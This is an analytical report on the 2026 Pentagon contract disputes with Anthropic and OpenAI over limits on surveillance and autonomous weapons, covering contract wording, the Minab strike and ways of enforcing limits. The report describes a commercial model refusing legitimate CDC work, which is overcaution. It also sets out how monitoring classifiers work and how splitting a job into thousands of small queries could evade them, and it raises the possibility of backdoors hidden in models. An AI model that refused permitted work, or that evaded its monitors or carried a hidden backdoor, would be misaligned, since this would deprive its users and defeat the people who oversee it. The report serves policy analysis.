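The Pentagon said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or to remove people from targeting decisions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the dispute might rest on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". Much of the dispute also concerned the words "as appropriate" in the Pentagon's drafts. Michael described a clause under which the Pentagon would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override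 or disable the AI "as appropriate". The clause would no longer require an override if officials decided that one was inappropriate, perhaps because an enemy might seize control of the override mechanism. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the new language came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

### The Minab school strike

A strike on a school in southern Iran shows how much Anthropic's weapons limit allows. On 28 February, the first day of US operations against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including 120 children, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). In June the Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

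US Central Command, which ran the campaign, was using the Maven Smart System, which included Claude. Manson and Chang (2026) write in *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* that Claude and other AI tools help Maven's users generate "points of interest". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) describes the tools more bluntly as generating targets, ranking them and helping to match weapons to them. Nobody has shown that Claude was involved in the Minab strike. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a New York Times report that preliminary findings pointed to outdated targeting data, and Science Friday cites the same newspaper's report that US officials thought AI was unlikely to be to blame.

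In a Bloomberg interview published on 10 June, Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude had played, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models. But he said the use had not violated the company's policies. Anthropic had established the principle that "a human makes the final decision", which he thought "was obeyed here".

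The Next Web correctly objected that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether the principle was obeyed. At best, Amodei was inferring what happened in Minab from how Maven normally works. But his reading of the limit is sound, because the limit is about who decides, and a person who approves a target based on an old map has still made the decision.

The pace of the campaign makes this a serious weakness. Central Command said it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, and 13,000 by 6 April, or about 340 a day. Many officers can review targets at once, so these averages do not show how long anyone spent on a single decision. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned that human approval at such speeds could become a "rubber stamp". Laperruque cites the precedent of Israel's "Lavender"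 system, whose users spent less than a minute on each target it generated. The published descriptions of Anthropic's limit include no minimum review time or requirements for what the reviewer must check.

### OpenAI's text of 28 February

OpenAI published two paragraphs of its contract. They first allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The sentences that follow are supposed to narrow this permission.

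The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this ban applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "independently" leaves room for a model to direct weapons under human supervision. The excerpt does not specify how close that supervision must be, so an officer who watches a screen and can press a stop button might be enough.

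The condition about human control weakens the ban further, because the ban applies only to weapons for which some other rule requires human control. The most obvious source of such a requirement is Directive 3000.09, but it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not the same as human control over each attack. The red line in OpenAI's announcement, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", has no such condition.

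OpenAI's third red line has the same problem. The contract bars the system from taking over high-stakes decisions only if they "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". It would therefore not ban a social-credit score if no law or policy required a human to approve it. The contract also requires testing of autonomous systems under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon has to do anyway.

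The surveillance paragraph requires any handling of private information for "intelligence activities" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333, the National Security Act of 1947 and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign-intelligence purpose. Agencies buy data and incidentally collect Americans' messages under largely the same authorities. The paragraph also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

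EFF, a digital-rights group, asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. Read literally, the word excludes very little, because monitoring with a stated purpose and a date for deleting the data is already constrained. The phrase "private information" limits the clause further. Critics told Axios that it does not cover location, browsing and financial records that anyone can buy, and SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported that the wording did not prevent the use of brokers' data. The clause's last sentence rules out domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws.

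None of these sentences clearly forbids anything that the law allows. The word "unconstrained" comes closest, but the phrase "as consistent with these authorities" ties its meaning to existing law.

### The additions of 2 March

After criticism from staff and users, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on surveillance to their contract. The first forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second states that the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", expressly including buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports the same language.

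The new text was a real improvement. It covers bought data, which the Pentagon had refused to rule out for Anthropic. It also omits the word "mass", so it could protect even a single American. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, wrote in comments that thezvi reproduces that the language, "if executed in good faith", goes beyond current law. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

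Carson then imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around the clause. FISA, which the clause cites, defines surveillance roughly as using a device to acquire the contents of communications. By that definition, analysing a purchased list of phone locations is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a one-off search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight might be neither. And "the Department understands" could be weaker than a plain statement that the contract prohibits something.

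The wording of the clause provides a good reply to part of this argument, because it names the "use" of commercially acquired data as one way to carry out prohibited surveillance. Those words would have almost no effect if analysing bought data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, and courts usually avoid readings that make contract terms pointless. The argument about a one-off search is harder to answer.

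The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" create a separate gap. As EFF points out, the government has long maintained that it picks up Americans' communications only incidentally. If an office bought the prayer app's data to study foreigners, knowing that it would also receive the locations of nearly a million Americans, it could still say that the Americans were not its target. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the caveat about intention was a "get out of jail free card".

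OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the system. This matters because those agencies run the largest surveillance programmes. But neither of the two new sentences contains this affirmation. The company said in its announcement that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", while its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would take "a follow-on modification to our contract". Carson doubted that the contract contains the exclusion, because such an exclusion would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on Iran.

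Even a firm exclusion of intelligence agencies would leave other parts of the Pentagon free to analyse data on Americans. Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app's data, is a military command, not an intelligence agency. Laperruque asks whether an excluded agency could get another office to run a task for it, and how the exclusion would apply to joint task forces that include intelligence staff. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, reportedly told a colleague that the contract does not cover work under Title 50, the part of federal law that generally governs covert intelligence. But the Defense Intelligence Agency also works under Title 10, which governs military operations, and Nolan reports that legal scholars find the boundary between the two titles increasingly blurred.

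### Whether the contract fixes the law as it stood

A contract that relies on the law offers less protection if the law is later weakened. OpenAI says its contract prevents this by referring to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if the rules change. Mulligan said OpenAI intended "lawful" to mean lawful when the contract was signed.

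The published text supports this claim only where it cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names. Congress has amended both many times, and the contract does not specify a version. Neither the permission for "all lawful purposes" nor the reference to "Department policy" in the weapons ban has a date.

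A national security lawyer consulted for Astral Codex Ten's post was very sceptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. Jain likewise told Nolan that nothing in the released text would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies. thezvi accepts that the contract may fix the 2023 directive in place, but thinks the directive is not much of a barrier in practice.

The update that Trump ordered in June could test OpenAI's claim. If the Pentagon issues a looser directive, OpenAI could still argue that the 2023 testing standards apply, because the contract cites them by date. But the new directive would more likely determine whether "Department policy requires human control".

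### Example: the movements of a million Americans

Suppose a Pentagon office that is not an intelligence agency buys a year of phone-location data from a broker and asks a model to map where a million Americans live, work, worship and meet. The government would probably call the purchase lawful, although no court has ruled on that.

Anthropic's limit forbids this, whether or not the purchase is legal. It is almost exactly the case Amodei described. The office might claim a counterintelligence purpose, which Anthropic supports in general, but mapping a million people to find a few spies is still mass surveillance in any ordinary sense. Anthropic's position would be less certain if the office asked only about one suspect's contacts.

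OpenAI's text of 28 February probably allows the office to monitor people with purchased data. The office would first argue that it has a lawful purpose, and then that the data is not "private information" because any company could have bought it. If that failed, it could point to a purpose, an access rule and a deletion date to show that the monitoring was not "unconstrained". The requirement of a foreign-intelligence purpose might prevent the monitoring, but it too applies only to private information. OpenAI says that the contract, existing law and its own safeguards together rule out mass surveillance.

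The additions of 2 March change the answer. The clause explicitly covers purchased data, and the office can hardly call the Americans incidental when it has asked for a map of their movements. On an ordinary reading, this is deliberate tracking, which the contract forbids. A careful lawyer would therefore change the request. The office could buy data on everyone near a foreign port, including a million Americans, or replace the map with thousands of separate questions about who was at a certain place on a certain day. The contract might allow either approach, and the office would learn much the same things.

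### Example: a drone swarm

A commander wants 200 armed drones to destroy air-defence vehicles in a valley. A model examines the drones' camera images, picks out the vehicles and assigns a drone to each. The commander sets the area and the time, but nobody approves the individual attacks.

Directive 3000.09 does not forbid the swarm, but because the swarm can attack as well as defend, senior officials must approve it before development and again before use. It also has to pass the tests. A similar swarm that only shot down incoming drones over a US base, with an operator supervising, would not need the senior review.

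Anthropic's limit forbids the attacking swarm because the model both selects and attacks the targets. The limit would allow the swarm if an officer approved each vehicle. If the officer instead approved a list of forty vehicles with one click, a person would still be in the loop, so the weapon would not be fully autonomous by Amodei's definition. A stricter definition would require a separate decision on each attack. Read literally, Anthropic's limit also covers the defensive swarm, even though some navy ships already have automatic missile defences that Astral Codex Ten's post describes as clearly appropriate.

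OpenAI's February text probably allows the attacking swarm once the Pentagon has approved and tested it. The ban applies only where a rule requires human control, and the directive under which the senior officials would have approved the weapon does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon could also argue that the model does not direct the swarm "independently", because the commander set its task. The March additions cover only surveillance, so they do not change this.

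OpenAI argues that its contract rules out fully autonomous weapons because it supplies its models only through the cloud, while such weapons would need the model to run on the drone itself ("edge deployment"). Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in a data centre can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. This is possible, but drones controlled this way need a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Cloud-only supply therefore makes many autonomous weapons less practical but does not forbid them.

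### OpenAI's reply and the unpublished terms

OpenAI's main reply to its critics is that the clauses are only one of several protections. It also points to its control over its safety systems, the cloud-only arrangement and its own security-cleared staff who work with the Pentagon, and says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. It adds that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. On this view, critics who find loopholes in single words are ignoring the practical obstacles to exploiting them.

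Whether those obstacles help depends partly on contract terms that no outsider has seen. If the Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", it could object when OpenAI's filters block a lawful request. According to the newsletter thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about wording because they believed an all-lawful-uses clause would make it illegal to build in refusals of lawful requests. In the newsletter's view, the March additions help because they give OpenAI grounds to build filters around its own understanding of surveillance.

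OpenAI weakened its case by getting a basic point wrong. When a user on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan answered that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept contrasted this with a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which described how the Pentagon collected such data. When asked for more of the contract's text, Mulligan wrote, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

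Neither Anthropic's contract nor OpenAI's is public in full. The unpublished text of Anthropic's includes the wording of both limits and any definition of "mass". The unpublished text of OpenAI's includes the terms that exclude intelligence agencies and give OpenAI control of its safety systems, any definitions of "surveillance", "tracking" and "unconstrained", and any rule on which clause takes priority when two conflict. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing the contract. To explain the gap between the company's claims and its published text, he suggested that OpenAI might know its red lines are "fake" and want the clauses for publicity, or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon.

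## How limits are enforced once a model is in use

Amodei could not say what Claude had done in the Minab strike because Anthropic had no way to see whether anyone kept to the two limits in its contract. A limit works only if someone who wants it kept learns of a breach and can act on it. Both are difficult on a classified network, where users are not allowed to discuss their work and most of the company's staff are not allowed to see it.

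In its announcement of 28 February, OpenAI called its red lines "more enforceable" because it would run its own safety systems (the training, filters and monitoring that limit what a model does), supply its models only through the cloud and keep security-cleared staff involved. It wrote that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies.

Some of the contract records behind these claims are now public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of them. The outlet obtained the records by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They cover the July 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, plus later amendments, though the government blacked out many passages. Only OpenAI's records include a contract for classified networks,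 and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the others.

### Refusals trained into the model

A company can train a model to decline certain requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, will not help a user rank targets for drone strikes. These refusals work equally well on a closed network, because they are part of the model and need no connection to the company. The company controls them until it delivers the model.

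A model can judge a request only from the information it is given. It cannot check whether an agency had a warrant for a table of phone locations, or whether an officer will review a list of targets before anyone fires. A user who leaves those facts out will probably get an answer. If the model refuses, the AI company doesn't hear about it unless the customer complains.

Training can also make a model refuse too much. The government's court briefs repeatedly cited refusals by the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make Claude usable for the agency's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or carelessness, or that it was unhappy with the fix. Anthropic says its government customers otherwise only praised Claude's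 performance. These refusals show that a commercial model can hinder legitimate government work, but they are weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail soldiers in battle.

Michael also complained more broadly to CNBC that Claude had a "different policy preference" built in, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He pointed to the "constitution", Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and said that soldiers could end up with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor". He was worried about a model that does the task but does it worse. Only careful testing would reveal this, whereas a user would notice a refusal.

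The Pentagon tried to use a contract to reduce how often OpenAI's models refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an amended agreement, labelled P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The agreement defines these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed a separate document, dated 6 February, agreeing to an expanded P00003.

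OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft, but that OpenAI rejected it and the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says none of its active contracts with the company contain the phrase. However, The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that confirmation. Some days after that, the lawyer said the document was not final and the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

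Nobody disputes that the Pentagon made the request. The denials deserve some weight because they are specific and the correct document would disprove them if they were false. They would deserve more if either party had produced that document. The contract of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". That may overstate it, since a model can refuse less often, as Claude Gov does, and still have safeguards. OpenAI says it does not supply "guardrails off" models. Neither company has published enough to tell whether the remaining refusals include surveillance of Americans and attacks without human approval, the uses that matter for the red lines.

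### Filters run by the company

A second barrier, outside the main model, is the "classifier", which Built In describes as a small model that monitors a large one and may block it from doing certain things. A company can change a classifier much faster than it can retrain the main model, so it can respond sooner to a new kind of misuse.

The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited version, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores. Presumably the Pentagon or one of its contractors can, which would give them a log of possible breaches of Anthropic's rules.

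OpenAI says it runs and updates its own classifiers, and that its set-up will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Nolan reported that OpenAI planned to enforce its limits partly through technical systems it had not yet built when it announced the deal. The announcement does not explain what the classifiers look for, who receives an alert or what happens next.

A competent filter should easily catch a request to map the movements of a million Americans. But if an office split the job into thousands of questions about single addresses, each would look like ordinary investigative work, and the filter could detect the pattern only by linking requests across users and weeks.

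Limits on autonomous weapons are even harder to enforce by filtering requests to a model. A request to rank the vehicles in a drone's video looks the same whether an officer then approves each attack or a program automatically fires at the top-ranked vehicle. Whether the use crosses the red line depends on that later step, which the filter cannot check.

Somebody also has to read the alerts. On a classified network, that person needs a clearance and, usually, access to the secure site, and cannot share an alert with colleagues who lack clearances. Blocking requests automatically would avoid the delay of human review, but Michael feared a mistaken block during an operation.

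### Cloud-only deployment and autonomous weapons

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning that the model runs on the weapon itself, and this is true of some weapons. A drone whose signal is jammed has to recognise moving vehicles with its own computer. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles cannot wait several seconds for an answer from a distant data centre. Weapons of this kind generally use small, specialised software. The Intercept cites a New York Times report of 24 August on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips, which were presumably on board.

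The argument fails where choosing the target and hitting it are separate steps. Suppose a model in a data centre studies satellite images, picks out a missile launcher and sends its coordinates to a cruise missile. The missile needs the coordinates only once, before launch, and can then fly with conventional guidance. Neither jamming its radio link nor a ten-second delay would protect the target. If no person approves the attack, the model and the missile together are a fully autonomous weapon by the ordinary definition, even though the model runs in the cloud.

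The Maven Smart System already does much of this, but people make the final decisions. Removing human approval would require changing procedures and software, but not loading a language model onto a weapon. Cloud-only deployment therefore makes it hard to use OpenAI's models inside a drone in combat, but does little to prevent their use in choosing fixed targets for weapons elsewhere.

Cloud deployment may also let the company monitor how its model is used, because every request passes through the cloud. Whether it can do so depends on who runs that cloud. Claude was also used for classified work through Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic saw none of that use. If OpenAI does operate its safety systems in the cloud, it has an advantage that Anthropic lacked, but the advantage comes from running the filters, which the cloud only makes easier.

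### Cleared staff and audit rights

People can notice things that a filter misses. An engineer who sits with a targeting team can see whether officers check the model's suggestions or simply accept them. OpenAI promised that engineers would work alongside the government and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop", but it did not define that phrase.

The contract of 27 February confirms the first part. OpenAI's engineers will help government employees install and use the system, and the company may send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. In the published wording, their task is to make the system work. That doesn't prevent them from reporting misuse, but they see what their hosts show them, and secrecy law limits whom they can tell. They also need to keep the department satisfied as a customer.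 Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies military AI, described such engineers to The Intercept as "working in lockstep" with the department.

The 2025 agreements also let all four companies learn about the Pentagon's plans. The Pentagon may brief them on "operational missions and threats", and they take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. They also advise on strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models. However, the Pentagon chooses what goes into a briefing, and companies that know its plans for a model don't necessarily know how it has been used. Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in companies assessing the risks of their own products and would prefer independent assessors.

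An audit right would go further, because it would entitle the company or an outside inspector to examine records of actual use. They could start with the risk scores that Claude Gov already logs. No company has published an audit clause. OpenAI's contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which could contain one, but the government blacked out the whole section, and the heading does not make clear who oversees whom. The Google and xAI papers released so far have no such section, but they do not include those companies' classified-network contracts, which may have one.

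Outsiders know less about these limits than the companies do. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the Pentagon in July that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". OpenAI researcher Noam Brown welcomed the additions to the company's contract in March but wrote that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

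A company without an audit right can still ask how its model is being used, but Anthropic's experience makes that look risky. Michael's memorandum of 2 March listed, among the reasons for treating the company as a threat, that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He added that the use was clearly permitted. He was referring to an Anthropic executive's exchange with Palantir about the Maduro raid. Whatever the executive meant, other suppliers now have a reason not to ask similar questions.

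### The "kill switch" dispute

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic had too much control over Claude. It feared that the company would disable or alter the model in the middle of an operation. Michael's memorandum also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a March filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government extended the fear of interference to changes made "before or during" operations.

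Anthropic replied in court that it "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff cannot log into a military system to modify a model, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that the company cannot operate or access classifiers or other monitoring once the model supports military operations through a partner's platform.

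A deployed model is a fixed set of numbers, so it does not learn from its users or drift as it encounters new data. Anthropic cannot patch it remotely. To change Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one. The government offered no evidence of a technical route into its systems, and by August its lawyers had largely abandoned the claim of backdoor access.

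A weaker concern remains about sabotage before deployment. Anthropic accepts that it can influence a model at that stage, and the military will keep needing new models. In theory, a hostile supplier could train a hidden behaviour into the next one and tests might miss it, as an appeals judge suggested at a hearing in May (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). But this risk applies to every AI company, and the government's lawyer suggested at the hearing that the main issue was trust. Anthropic answers that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet.

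Judging by its own announcement, OpenAI has more of the power that the Pentagon feared than Anthropic had. A company that runs the filters and can update them can block a request in the middle of an operation, by mistake or on purpose. Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the day Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more. The blacked-out oversight section may also restrict when OpenAI can intervene, which would make its control weaker than the announcement suggests.

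A company that can block a forbidden use of its model can also interrupt a permitted one. In defending itself in court, Anthropic therefore admitted that it could not enforce its own limits. The Pentagon could reduce the risk of interruption by having a second model ready, or by agreeing that filters may flag requests but not block them. Flagging would still alert the company to a possible breach, but only after it had occurred.

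### Ending the contract

OpenAI said in its announcement that if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract, we could terminate it", but that it did not expect this to happen.

To use that right safely, OpenAI would have to discover the breach by the means described above and then prove that the use broke the contract. The contract's wording gives the Pentagon ample room to dispute such a claim, and much of the evidence would be classified. If OpenAI withdrew over a use that turned out to be permitted, OpenAI itself would be in breach.

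Ending a contract also does not necessarily end the model's use. Anthropic cannot shut down a model that is already on military systems, so it would have to rely on the Pentagon and its contractors to remove it. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was still using Claude in the Iran campaign, including to identify targets, which the phase-out period allowed. OpenAI is in a better position if it really runs the service, because it could presumably stop serving the model.

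The most serious weakness of enforcing limits by leaving is that the government can punish the supplier or try to make it stay. The government designated and banned Anthropic when the company had only declined new terms. Hegseth also announced that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. He had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have forced the company to keep supplying Claude without its limits. A supplier that ended its contract during a war, over a use the Pentagon considered lawful, could expect at least as much pressure.

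The threat works because a designation can cost a company far more than its Pentagon contract is worth. Directors could reasonably overlook a doubtful case of surveillance rather than risk that loss.

OpenAI's reply covers only part of this. It has a right to terminate, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated. It can also say that its filters and staff should stop most breaches before termination comes up, but none of this makes it safe for OpenAI to leave. A federal judge overturned one of Anthropic's two designations in August, which should make such threats less credible, but Anthropic had waited almost six months by then. A supplier's departure would also hurt the Pentagon less now than in February, because by 1 May the department had announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to put their technology on classified systems.

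Smaller remedies would be easier to use. A contract could let the company suspend one office's access, require the Pentagon to investigate an alert within a set number of days, or send disputes to an arbitrator with a security clearance. The company could object to a single misuse without ending its relationship with the Pentagon. If OpenAI's contract contains any such remedies, they are in the parts the government has not released.

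## What each side said in public, checked against the record

Because the contracts are largely secret, most people followed the dispute through social media posts, company announcements and remarks by unnamed officials. Anthropic's lawsuit has since made emails, internal memos and sworn declarations public. Outsiders can now use these documents to check five claims that shaped opinion in February and March 2026.

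| Claim | Who made it | How far it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations | Hegseth, 27 February | Mostly wrong. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses of Claude and was open to exceptions. |
| The Pentagon wanted mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Supporters of Anthropic, February and March | Unproven as a plan. The Pentagon did want to keep its legal freedom, above all to analyse data on Americans in bulk. |
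| OpenAI's deal had the same red lines as Anthropic's and more safeguards | OpenAI, 28 February | The principles match but the February contract terms were weaker. OpenAI may have more technical control. |
| Military contractors must stop all business with Anthropic | Hegseth, 27 February | Wrong in law, as government lawyers conceded. |
| Anthropic is "woke" | Trump, 27 February | Unsupported. The Pentagon's stated reasons for the designation were different. |

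### The "veto" over military operations

Hegseth wrote on X on 27 February that Anthropic's "true objective" was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A day earlier his chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, had posted that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic*.

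Michael then put the accusation into his memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic's restrictive terms would give the company "an operational veto", and that in the talks it had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". An approval role would be a far bigger demand than a list of forbidden uses, because it suggests that someone at Anthropic would sign off on missions.

Michael did not explain the phrase until his court declaration of 24 March. He was referring to the meeting of 4 December 2025, where Anthropic discussed exceptions to its red lines. He said Anthropic expected the Pentagon to call in real time to request an exception.

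The offer that Michael described as a power grab would have given the Pentagon more freedom than a flat ban. Under a flat ban, an officer could never use Claude for something the contract forbids, whereas the offer would have let the officer call Anthropic and ask for an exception, which the company might have granted.

Hegseth's claim has some basis. For this small group of uses, a company employee would have made the decision by phone, possibly during a battle, and no commander would want to depend on that. The Pentagon also had no other supplier ready, so a refusal might have left the commander without a good substitute for Claude. But Anthropic would have decided only whether the military could use Claude. The commander could still have used other tools or had a person approve each attack.

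Other evidence counts against the claim. According to Judge Rita Lin's 26 March opinion temporarily blocking the government's measures (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*), Anthropic had proposed contract language expressly giving up any authority over operations. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, swore that the company had never tried to dictate how the government conducts its missions. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic could neither see what military users did with Claude nor switch it off, so its "veto" would have amounted to a right to complain, sue or leave.

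Michael also complained, more modestly, that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". That was accurate, since a red line that forbade only illegal uses would add little to the law.

### Whether the Pentagon wanted surveillance and autonomous weapons

Many of Anthropic's supporters took the Pentagon's refusal as evidence of what it planned to do. The newsletter thezvi made one of the more careful versions of this argument in early March. It reported that in the last days of the talks the Pentagon "insisted upon analysis of large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans", and argued that this showed what officials really cared about. Parnell had answered a blunter version on 26 February, when he said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, and called the story "fake".

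Anthropic itself did not accuse the Pentagon of planning either use. A source close to the company said it was offering a judgment about product safety, not making that accusation, according to *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026). The source warned that models behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, which in a weapon could mean "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation". The court's two opinions describe the negotiations in detail and mention no plan for either use.

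But if the Pentagon had no interest in these uses, a written ban should have made little difference to it. Its refusal has several possible explanations.

Officials objected to a supplier setting any limits. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in every contract, and on 27 February he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Claude for every lawful purpose. That objection explains much of the rhetoric, but not why the Pentagon accepted a written limit in OpenAI's contract three days later. The limit covers surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with purchased data, and thezvi points out that it is incompatible with a demand for unfettered access.

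The Pentagon may also have worried about how far a ban would reach. In an interview for *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, explained that data brokers sell files that mix Americans with foreigners. If an analyst runs a language model over such a file to find a foreign agent, the model also processes the Americans' records. A government lawyer could reasonably fear that a loosely worded ban on "mass surveillance" would make routine foreign intelligence work a breach of contract. That is a good reason to negotiate a definition rather than reject every ban.

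Finally, the Pentagon may have wanted to keep its options open. Parnell described the department's present intentions, but a contract also binds later officials, who may have other plans. As Toh noted, the Pentagon's own rules let senior officials approve fully autonomous weapons. Parnell could therefore truthfully deny any interest in such weapons while his colleagues protected the right to build them later.

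Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, doubted that surveillance was at stake. She told Hendrix that gathering intelligence on Americans falls outside the Pentagon's traditional work, and the dispute would make more sense if it were with the NSA or the FBI. Toh replied that the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and that outsiders don't know how far it shares information and systems with the rest of the department.

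The Pentagon's wish to keep its options open, together with the difficulty of defining surveillance, seems the best explanation for the dispute on that issue. On weapons, the two sides had probably found acceptable wording, according to thezvi. thezvi also reported that the Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers saw as a loophole, but would not give up bulk analysis of data on Americans. This account rests partly on private sources, though it fits Axios' report that the Pentagon refused to promise not to collect such data.

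Parnell's denial and the supporters' suspicion can therefore both be partly true. Officials may have had no programme that they would call mass surveillance but still have wanted to analyse purchased records of millions of people, which Anthropic would call mass surveillance.

### OpenAI's "same red lines" and "more guardrails"

OpenAI said on 28 February that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It also said it had Anthropic's two red lines and a third.

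The red lines match as statements of principle, but the limits in the February contract mostly follow existing law and policy. According to The Hacker News, a Trump administration official described "all lawful use" as the basis of the deal.

OpenAI also described its weapons limit in two ways. Its announcement ruled out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". On X, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", and said the Pentagon already reflected it in law and policy. Altman's version is much weaker, because a commander can be responsible for a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets, just as a commander is responsible for a minefield. His version is close to what the Pentagon's directive requires, and the contract matches his version more closely than it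 matches the announcement.

OpenAI was in a poor position to compare its safeguards with Anthropic's. According to thezvi, it believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms, so the two companies never discussed them. OpenAI hedged its main claim with "we think" and added "based on what we know" further down the page. It also admitted it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach the same deal.

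Accounts of Anthropic's safeguards conflict. The newsletter thezvi reported that Claude Gov had filters that could refuse requests and that Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court under oath that Claude Gov's monitoring could not block anything and that Anthropic could not see its results. Anthropic had a motive to play down its control, since the government was accusing it of having too much. But the government had strong reason to challenge Ramasamy's testimony and did not, so the testimony deserves more weight than the newsletter's account.

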